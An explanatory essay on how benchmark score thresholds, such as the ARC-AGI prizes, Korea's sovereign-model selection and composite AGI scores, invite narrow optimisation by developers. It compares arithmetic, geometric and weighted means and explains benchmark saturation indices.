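# How benchmark thresholds invite narrow optimisation, and how to judge a threshold that has been passed

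## Why a benchmark threshold is worth optimising for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. They usually publish each system's result as a single number. Some of these results have changed the direction of the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links the decline in AI funding after the late 1980s partly to poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark. It also links the rise of today's neural networks to a 2012 contest on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark.

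Benchmark scores now also have direct consequences. When a system reaches a particular score, a prize may fall due, a bet may pay out, or a government may decide which companies get computing power. A developer may also announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though researchers disagree about the definition. A benchmark-threshold regime is an arrangement in which a benefit or loss follows once a benchmark score passes a set value. Anyone working under one has a reason to raise the score in the easiest way available, which may not make the system more capable in general.

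### From answers to a headline score

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the computer scientist François Chollet began in 2019. In the original format, the system sees a few examples of one grid of coloured squares changing into another, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a system gets two guesses at each test grid. It scores 1 if either guess matches the correct grid exactly and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average, so a system that gets 170 of 200 grids right scores 85%.

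That average is the headline score, the single number a developer or leaderboard puts forward. It has value even where no formal threshold exists. By the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC-AGI results in the documents that accompany their models, according to ARC Prize (2025). The headline score also hides detail. In early 2025, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo complained in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that many developers give one accuracy figure per benchmark without breaking down which kinds of question the model got wrong. A composite score, such as the ten-domain AGI score of Hendrycks and co-authors, hides more by combining several domains or benchmarks into one number.

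Benchmarks usually test a language model together with other software. The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window. Text outside the window doesn't affect the answer unless something adds it, as retrieval does by fetching text from a database or the web. A tool is a program the model can call while it works, such as a calculator, a search engine or an environment for running code. The scaffold is the software that connects these parts. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, manages its memory and determines when to retry or stop.

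A scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two scaffold settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning. The other turned on compaction, which summarises the older part of a long session so that the session still fits in the context window. Careful publishers therefore name the scaffold next to the score. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the "Standard harness" (harness is another word for scaffold).

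### Real thresholds and their terms

The ARC Prize Foundation runs yearly contests on these benchmarks, and the target for its ARC-AGI-2 contest is 85%. The score must come from a held-out set, meaning test questions the organisers keep from developers so that nobody can fit a system to them. Entries run without internet access and on limited hardware, and their makers must publish the code. No team reached 85% in 2024, when the contest used the previous version of the benchmark, or in 2025, when the winners scored 24%.

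For 2026, the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, ARC Prize tied the prize money less closely to the threshold. It promised $425,000 to the top eligible entry whatever its score, and kept 85% as the condition for a bonus, first advertised as $200,000 for the first eligible solution to reach that score. In the results, announced on 4 December, four teams passed 85% and shared a bonus of $150,000, with Yi-Chia Chen first at 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

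The sister contest has a much stricter cut-off. ARC-AGI-3 has an agent play small games without instructions, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100%. First place without a perfect score earns $40,000. The 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% outside the contest, with a scaffold that carries its reasoning from one move to the next. But ARC Prize's general rules exclude models that run over the internet, so the $700,000 remains unclaimed.

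South Korea's government uses benchmarks to help decide which AI teams get hardware. In 2025 its science ministry invited teams to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build applications on. According to AI Matters, the goal is to reach at least 95% of the performance of the latest global models released in the previous six months. The ministry calls this a "moving target", Asia Business Daily reports, because the bar rises whenever a foreign laboratory releases something better. Teams that advance past each stage receive more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI.

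Digital Today reported that in the first cut, in January 2026, NC AI failed to clear the benchmark threshold, while Naver Cloud cleared it but was eliminated because the ministry judged that its model did not meet the rule on domestic development. The second cut, in August, was based on total points. An Se-jun (안세준, 2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, gives the weights as 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for users' ratings. The three surviving teams each got GPU support worth about 40 billion won over six months. The fourth, Motif Technologies, was eliminated despite what Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, calls a strong showing on global benchmarks.

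The first and fourth teams were only 4 points apart out of the 40 available for benchmarks, and the vice-minister in charge said no single category had decided the outcome. With margins that thin, a few benchmark points could plausibly have changed who stayed in. A third stage is under way. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee (2026) expects the ministry to name two finalists in February 2027.

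The European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which developers face extra duties, but it sets no score that triggers them. Under Article 51 (text at ai-act-law.eu), those duties apply to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A model counts as posing such risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to evaluate with methods "including indicators and benchmarks". The article's only number is for training, and a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

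The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Springlex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) lists the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation first. Benchmarks and evaluations of capability come later, again with no figure. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu says only that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality".

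The Act may yet adopt a numerical benchmark threshold. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, proposes identifying high-impact models by combining a diverse set of benchmarks through principal components analysis, which condenses many correlated scores into a few underlying measures. A legal cut-off on the result would be a true benchmark threshold, although developers might prefer to score low.

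The most famous AGI threshold, by contrast, was never publicly tied to a benchmark. From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces how the definition of AGI changed. OpenAI's charter defined it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which is hard to enforce as a contract term. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed to define it more concretely, as systems able to generate the maximum profits that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

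In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until it did. Six months later the companies removed the financial trigger. Payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026), and Willison reads this as the end of the clause. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake had turned first to profit and then to expert judgement as tests of AGI. A $100 billion profit test is hard to pass, though a company might pass it with quite narrow products.

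Thresholds also matter to people who don't build AI systems, such as forecasters. A forecasting question on Mantic resolves "yes" if the ARC Prize Foundation awards any part of its Grand Prize before 1 January 2027 for an entry scoring at least 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's win as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, which appears to settle the question. Forecasters win or lose based on whether the prize is awarded, regardless of how the winner produced the score.

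### What a cut-off does to effort

Economists and social scientists worried about this kind of pressure long before AI developers did. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". This is Goodhart's law. He was writing about relations between money, income and interest rates that had looked stable until the authorities tried to use them to guide policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased the law in its popular form, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

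The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law does not cover this distortion of the activity itself. Campbell thought school tests were reasonable indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but that once scores became the aim, the tests would lose their value as indicators and the teaching would suffer too.

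Both laws apply to any measure under pressure. A cut-off adds something of its own, because of the shape of the reward. Suppose a developer earns a fixed sum for every point on a benchmark. Each point is then worth the same, and the developer stops when the next one costs more than it brings in. Now replace this with a reward B that arrives in full at a threshold T:

reward = 0 if the score is below T, and B if the score is T or higher.

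A point is now worth nothing if it leaves the score below T or comes after the score has reached T. The point that brings the score to T is worth all of B. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, leaving aside the interim prizes, a leading team at 99% would receive $40,000, and the last point would bring it another $700,000.

A developer at 83% with a threshold at 85% needs two more points and has little reason to care how it gets them. Training a more capable model might add them and would also raise results on many other benchmarks, but it is slow and expensive. Practising on similar puzzles, rewriting the scaffold or allowing more attempts may add the same two points within a week. A developer at 30% may not try to reach the threshold. The incentive to stop just past the threshold is somewhat weaker when a team cannot see its score on the held-out questions, because it needs a margin of safety. A prize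 for the top score also weakens this incentive, and gave ARC-AGI-2 teams a reason to keep going past 85%.

In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied Chicago's public schools after two reforms, a district scheme in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002. Both held schools to account for how many pupils reached a set standard. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils tested under the new rules with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Pupils in the middle of the range improved noticeably in reading and mathematics. The weakest pupils did not, and the evidence of gains for the strongest was mixed, as one would expect if teachers gave more of their time to pupils they could realistically help to reach the standard.

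### The parts of a score

It helps to write a headline score as a sum:

headline score = ability + task familiarity + leaked answers + scaffold and tools + selection and noise.

This breakdown is a rough accounting rather than an exact formula. The parts interact, since a good scaffold may help a strong model far more than a weak one, and nobody can work out the size of each part from a published result. Still, a developer can try to increase each one.

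A benchmark score can reflect ability, task familiarity and leaked answers. The benchmark is meant to measure ability. Task familiarity comes from practice with the format and type of task, as when a pupil works through past papers. Answers leak through contamination, when the benchmark's own questions or answers are in the training data or the model can access them during the test. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related complaint about exams written for people, such as the bar exam. She said they fail to separate a system that repeats its training data from one that can learn flexibly, so a machine that passes may lack the skills a pass would imply in a person.

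Even the people who build a system find it hard to isolate how much the scaffold contributes to its score. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with an openly available model. Separate agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another component then inspects and revises their answers. The entry removes parts of the model and stores the rest at lower precision so that it fits on the permitted hardware. One selected submission also uses further training. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Some of those choices would presumably help on other work, while others exist because of the contest's hardware and time limits.

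A system can pass a threshold through noise and selection, without any engineering. Suppose a system has an 84% chance of solving any one grid, and the test has 200 grids and a threshold of 85%. The system is one percentage point below the standard, but if its successes are independent, it has about a 39% chance of reaching the required 170 by luck. If its developer runs the test three times and reports the best run, the same system's chance of passing rises to roughly 78%.

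A rising score is not suspect in itself, because optimising for a benchmark can also produce real ability. Researchers competed hard on ImageNet, and the winning methods went on to transform the field. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine. ARC-AGI is a more recent example. The Decoder attributes the near-ceiling scores on the benchmark's first two versions largely to scaffolding, but also says that reaching them took real breakthroughs in capability.

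A motive to inflate scores is therefore weak evidence of inflation, which has to be shown case by case. In August 2026, during a dispute over "benchmaxxing", the tuning of models to known tests, the Korean ministry asked Artificial Analysis, the firm responsible for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, to investigate. According to An Se-jun, the firm replied that it had found nothing to establish systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry left the complaint out of the scoring. The lack of such evidence does not show that the scores reflect general ability, but the ministry could hardly have marked a team down on suspicion alone.

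## What a composite score adds up, and how breadth can replace depth

With a composite score, unlike a single benchmark, a developer can gain the missing points in any of the parts, so easy progress in one area can make up for no progress in another. How far this can go depends on the formula that combines the parts. The ten-domain AGI score is a good example because its designers published their weights and critics have proposed specific alternatives.

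### Ten domains at a tenth each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human mental abilities. Psychologists built the map over more than a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as reasoning, are in the middle, and a single general factor, g, is at the top.

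Hendrycks and colleagues turn the middle level into ten domains and give each one 10% of the total "to prioritize breadth". They divide each domain's ten points among narrower tests and count a system that earns all 100 as AGI. The framework describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, so assessors can use the best tests available at the time, and two assessors may reach somewhat different scores. The published results for two OpenAI models are as follows.

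| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from recent experience. Ten of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4 came from images and sound, which GPT-4, as tested, could not process. The two models tied on speed and on both kinds of long-term memory. Handling new types of input does make a model more versatile, but someone who saw only the total scores of 27% and 57% might well assume that the model had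 improved in every area.

The domain scores are composites too, and their weights are easy to miss. Finding patterns is worth four of the ten points for reasoning, and planning is worth one. Speed has ten tests worth a point each, and one of them measures how fluently a system moves a mouse pointer, so planning counts for as much as pointer control.

Newer scores are hard to find. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only the same two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its frontier model's scores from the original table. The 57% therefore describes one 2025 model, and today's models could have quite different profiles.

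In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of GPT-6 Astra. Neither gave a definition or a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed, and finds evidence in several areas and no direct evaluation in others. It also warns against crediting Astra with the work of a stronger internal OpenAI model. A profile that combined several systems' best results would not describe any existing system.

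### What an average lets a developer trade

The AGI score is an arithmetic mean. With n domains and scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 100%,

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

With ten domains, one more point in any of them adds a tenth of a point to the total, no matter how strong the system already was in that domain.

Suppose a prize requires an average score of 80% across ten domains. A model scores 85% in eight domains, 60% in reasoning and 0% in memory storage, which averages 74%. To reach 80%, it needs 60 more percentage points in total across the domains. Its developer could gain them by raising memory storage from 0% to 60%, or by adding 7.5 points to each of the eight strong domains, taking them to 92.5%, while reasoning stays at 60% and memory storage at 0%.

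For a developer in 2025, improving the strong domains would have been the much easier option. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) judged that ordinary research and engineering could probably fix nearly all the areas where GPT-5 lost points. The exception was memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

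If a system must average T% across ten domains to pass, it can score as little as 10T − 900% in one domain when the other nine are perfect, or zero if that number is negative. A threshold of 80% allows two domains at zero, and a threshold of 90% allows one. At 95%, the weakest domain must score at least 50%.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% with nothing for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. Their definition avoids the problem by setting AGI at 100%, where no domain can make up for another. A lower threshold is tempting because perfection in every domain is a lot to ask, but it lets strong domains make up for weak ones. Khoja, a co-author of the framework, forecast a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could reach 95% with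 half marks for memory storage. Some of those marks might also come from capability contortions, the framework's term for using a strong ability or an outside aid to cover for a weak one.

### Means that penalise a weak domain

An obvious remedy is to combine the scores differently. Two common alternatives are

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

per-domain minimum = the smallest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ.

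A zero in any domain makes both the geometric mean and the minimum zero, so the model without memory storage fails however well it does elsewhere. Above zero, the geometric mean responds to proportional gains. Raising one domain from 40% to 44% helps as much as raising another from 80% to 88%, so developers have a reason to work on weak domains first. The minimum depends only on the weakest domain's score.

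Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence needs adequate competence in every essential domain, and that the arithmetic mean overstates progress by letting strengths offset weaknesses. Instead of settling on one stricter mean, Fourati uses a whole family of them:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which lowers the result even more when some scores are low. As p keeps falling, M(p) approaches the minimum score. The coherence score is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve on that interval divided by 2.

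Applying the coherence measure to the published domain scores lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%. Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%, one percentage point above the figure in the table, and a coherence score of 24%. GPT-5 scores 50% on the generalised mean at p = 0.5, 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean.

That 16% is odd, because the geometric mean of any profile containing a zero is exactly zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny floor value, but the choice of floor greatly affects the result. With GPT-5's profile from the table, a floor of one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while a floor of 1% gives about 39%. No realistic memory test could distinguish between those two floors, so the stricter end of the measure depends heavily on a number unrelated to the model.

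The same sensitivity exaggerates small gains near zero. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage. On the profile in the table, that change adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from about 15% to about 54%. A developer trying to pass a threshold on the geometric mean would have a much stronger reason to give a model some measurable memory than to make that memory good.

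The choice of mean matters less when no score is zero. Fourati also tried the method on 17 benchmarks that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. The model's lowest result was 23.4%, its average was about 72%, and its coherence score was 67%.

As outside support for GPT-5's score of 24%, Fourati points out that it is closer than 58% to the model's ARC-AGI-2 results, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. But the composite score and ARC-AGI-2 use different scales, and the comparison would be weak support even if they shared one.

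ARC-AGI-2 is also a poor measure of balance across domains. A contest entry has since scored 91.25% on it, and a system built for a puzzle contest doesn't need such balance.

Fourati's analysis of the domain scores is more persuasive. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs with half marks for finding patterns and zero for adapting to feedback. A geometric mean lowers the 70% to 19% with the framework's weights, and to about 5% with equal weights for the five skills. Anyone who wants to penalise unevenness therefore has to decide at which level to do it, and that choice can change the score several-fold.

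Stricter means also have a distortion of their own, which shows up when no domain is disastrous.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight domains at 92.5%, reasoning 60%, memory storage 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten domains at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Five domains at 100%, five at 60% | 80% | 77.5% | 60% |

With a threshold of 80% on the geometric mean, the even profile passes and the split one fails. But the split system might have perfect scores in reasoning, knowledge, working memory and both kinds of long-term memory, and be weak in domains such as hearing and speed. Many people would think it the more intelligent system. To pass, it would have to raise all five weak domains from 60% to 64%, or to 80% if the rule set that minimum for every domain. Penalising unevenness therefore favours systems that are adequate in every domain over those that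 excel in the domains that matter most.

### Which domains should count for more

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that weighting domains equally treats very different failures as the same. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage gets nine points from those two domains, the same total that another system gets from 90% on knowledge and zero on speed. But a slow system can still learn and reason over time, whereas one that stores nothing cannot build on experience.

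Reynolds thinks of general intelligence as a cluster of abilities together with the mechanisms that hold them together, much as shared ancestry and reproduction hold together the traits of a species. Abilities on which many others depend are central to the cluster and should count for more. The proposed weight for each domain is

weight = λ × g-loading + (1 − λ) × structural importance,

after scaling both quantities so that each sums to 1 across the domains. The g-loading is a measure of how closely an ability tracks the general factor in people. Structural importance is a judgement about which abilities others rely on, and λ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human data dominate.

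Reynolds offers one illustrative set of weights. Reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics get 13% each, and working memory gets 12%, as does reading and writing combined. Vision and hearing get 8% each, memory storage and memory retrieval get 7% each, and speed gets 6%.

These weights fit badly with the argument for them. Reynolds considers a lack of memory storage especially damaging, yet its weight falls from 10% to 7%. GPT-5's score rises from 57% to about 64%. The model in the worked example, with 92.5% in eight domains and no memory storage, now passes the 80% threshold with 81.5%. A system that was perfect apart from having no memory storage would get 93%.

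The likely reason is that g-loadings come from comparing people, nearly all of whom can form new memories. A loading measures how an ability varies alongside others within that group, but not what happens to a mind that lacks the ability altogether. Reynolds acknowledges that the loadings are only correlations, and that nobody can ethically disable a person's memory to see what else fails. Researchers could run that experiment on AI systems, and the paper proposes updating the weights as results come in. Until then, it recommends publishing both totals. A gap of more than 10 points between them would signal an uneven profile, and a gap of less than 5 would mean equal weights did little harm. GPT-5's gap is about 7, which falls in between.

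A second objection applies whatever the weights: the framework tests a system only once, so it cannot separate lasting abilities from temporary ones. Reynolds proposes teaching a system new material, then retesting it in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. Two further measures test whether its profile keeps its shape when conditions change and whether it corrects its mistakes when given feedback. The three scores are combined with a geometric mean, so 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.54, compared with 0.67 for a plain average. These figures are illustrative, as the paper reports no tests of real models.

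Even the choice of domains affects the total. A standard version of CHC theory has 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* explains that the framework drops six physical or sensory ones. The framework also splits long-term memory, which CHC theory treats as one broad ability, into storage and retrieval, which doubles its share under equal weights. If long-term memory had stayed whole, with its two halves counting equally, there would be nine domains, its share would fall from 20% to 11%, and GPT-5 would score about 61%.

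*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind framework with its own list of ten cognitive faculties. Composites built from existing benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, don't rely on a theory of the mind. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* combines nine tests, grouped under knowledge work, coding, science and general. A model could get much better at hearing or at remembering past sessions without raising its score on such an index.

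Psychology's experience with human tests helps only partly with this choice. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes between using a CHC-style score to describe how a system did on certain tests, to measure an underlying capability, and to predict performance elsewhere. Success at one of these does not establish the others. The paper cites a study in which ranking language models by human psychometric tests did not reproduce their ranking by behaviour on matched tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Those are attitudes, so the result provides little direct evidence about tests of reasoning or memory, but it shows that a test validated on people can mean something else when a model takes it.

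There is still a good argument for borrowing the list of domains from CHC theory. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the literature on human intelligence, which already contained a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a list fixed in advance by an independent theory prevents a developer from redefining AGI around whatever its latest model does well. That protection covers only the domains. People working on AI added the weights and the adapted tests later, and the century of research behind CHC theory does not validate them.

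Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this in their paper. They describe equal weights as one of many reasonable schemes, say that the total could mislead, and recommend publishing the full profile with it. That is probably the best answer available for a reader judging a model, but it is less useful to someone running a prize or drafting a law, who needs a rule that turns the profile into a yes or a no.

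### How the pass rule directs effort

Specialists in educational testing distinguish compensatory rules, which set a mark for the total, from conjunctive rules, which set a mark for every part. Britain's driving theory test is conjunctive, since candidates must pass both the multiple-choice questions and the hazard perception clips. Some rules fall in between. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks for AI and, according to AGI Society, would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Under this rule, a high score on one task cannot make up for failing another, but a system can fail two tasks completely and still pass.

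The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how the choice of what to reward redirects effort. In their multitask model, a worker divides limited time and attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. When the measured tasks pay more, the worker gives up more pay by spending time on the rest, and so neglects them. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. If the neglected work is valuable enough, the employer may do better with a fixed wage.

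Any ability that a composite leaves out is in the position of the teacher's unmeasured work. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical abilities such as movement and touch, so a developer aiming only at their score gains nothing by improving them. But a compensatory rule can also lead a developer to neglect an ability that the composite measures perfectly well, if it is expensive to improve. A developer who wants to reach the threshold as cheaply as possible will compare domains by

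gain per dollar = weight of the domain / cost of one more point in it.

If a point in the worked example costs $1 million in any strong domain and $5 million in memory storage, the 60 missing points cost $60 million from the strong domains and $300 million from memory. Memory is cheaper only if its weight is more than five times that of a strong domain. Equal weights and Reynolds's illustrative weights are both far below that ratio. In practice, each point would get more expensive as the strong domains approached 100%, but eight domains at 85% have 120 points of room between them, twice what the developer needs.

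Under a conjunctive rule, which sets a minimum score for each domain, a developer must improve memory until it reaches its minimum, however much effort that takes. Further progress in a domain that has reached its minimum does not count towards passing. Reynolds predicts that a threshold of 85% on the equal-weight average would push laboratories towards 85% in every domain instead of 95% in central ones. That prediction fits a conjunctive rule better, because an average gives no special reason to score evenly across domains.

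Measurement error is also a bigger problem for conjunctive rules than for averages. If errors are independent, a system good enough to clear each of ten minimums 95% of the time will clear all ten in one sitting only about 60% of the time. In an average, errors in different domains partly cancel out.

Reynolds suggests that regulators require independent safety audits once a system's weighted score exceeds 75%, its combined stability exceeds 0.85 and its retention of new material after three days exceeds 0.7. The exact numbers are placeholders, but all three conditions must hold. Requiring all three would make a prize harder to win, but it makes a legal duty easier to avoid, because a developer who doesn't want the audit only needs the system to fall short on one. A system that retained nothing between sessions would never trigger the audit, however capable it was at everything else.

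## Whether the benchmark still tells strong models apart

Whatever the pass rule, a benchmark's scores have to separate stronger systems from weaker ones, and benchmarks lose this ability as systems improve. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is a typical case. In September 2026, the top three models in the *GPQA Diamond* ranking by Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so first and third place were about one and a half questions apart. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

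Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score so alike that chance could explain the differences, and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close together but well below that limit, the benchmark is stagnant. It may become useful again when a new kind of model pulls ahead, as reasoning models did on some older tests. The definition of saturation doesn't include human performance, because models that all beat the human score can still differ measurably from one another.

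### A saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into a number between 0 and 1, using the scores of the first and fifth models on a leaderboard. They start with the standard error of each score, which is the typical size of the random error that comes from testing on a limited number of questions. For a score s (as a fraction) on n questions,

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α ).

With α = 1, this is the textbook formula. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, so a 500-question test counts as if it had about 22 questions. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

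The next step divides the gap between the two models by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² ).

Finally,

saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

Suppose the first model scores 92% on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth scores 90%.

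| α | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 8.6 points | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 500 | 1.8 points | 1.11 | 0.29 |

For the same models and questions, this benchmark's saturation is very high at α = 0.5 and low at α = 1. The same happens with Math-500, a real example from the study. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92, but with α = 1 it would be about 0.14.

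Akhtar and colleagues checked how much α matters. When they moved it from 0.5 to 1, the order of the benchmarks stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The index is therefore a reasonable way to compare how saturated benchmarks are, but not a very reliable way to tell whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

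The default setting probably exaggerates the noise. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-written questions, the first- and fifth-ranked models were 11.4 points apart. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as strong separation, yet R is 1.23, below the 1.96 required by the usual 95% test for a real difference.

Even α = 1 may be too cautious, because the formula treats the two scores as independent even though both models answered the same questions. In the 500-question example, the first model got 460 right and the fifth got 450. If the first solved the same 450 plus ten more, it was right on all ten questions where their results differed. Equally good models would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 500 tries. Others can make this much sharper comparison if the publisher releases results for each question.

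The index also uses the best score so far in place of the benchmark's ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 even though the top models score only about 79%. By the study's own definition, this looks like stagnation, but LiveBench still falls in the top band.

### What makes a benchmark last

The study covers 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from documents that large developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded the benchmarks' properties, and the study analysed how 14 of those properties relate to saturation. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Given what the index measures, the safest interpretation is that the leading models had similar scores on about half of the benchmarks developers rely on.

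Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was among the most consistent predictors of saturation when the analysis considered all the properties together. Citation counts had no clear effect after adjusting for age. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise for a fixed target, but acknowledge that their data cannot show the cause. Older benchmarks were also written for weaker models, which would produce the same pattern without narrow optimisation.

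Test set size was the other consistent predictor, and larger sets were less saturated. This is partly built into the formula, in which a larger n lowers the index for any given gap. Using more questions is still sound advice for detecting small differences.

Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. But the crowdsourced ones were older on average, so the effects of age and expert design are hard to separate. Expert design also delays saturation only for a limited time. The study names ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had stayed unsaturated, but systems have since come close to the maximum score on its first two versions.

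Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark creators should not rely on private test sets alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the best possible result for privacy, a simple count would have missed the usual 5% standard for significance, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time.

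Keeping a benchmark's questions private can't stop several models from becoming equally good at the task, so a private benchmark on which the top models tie may be working as intended.

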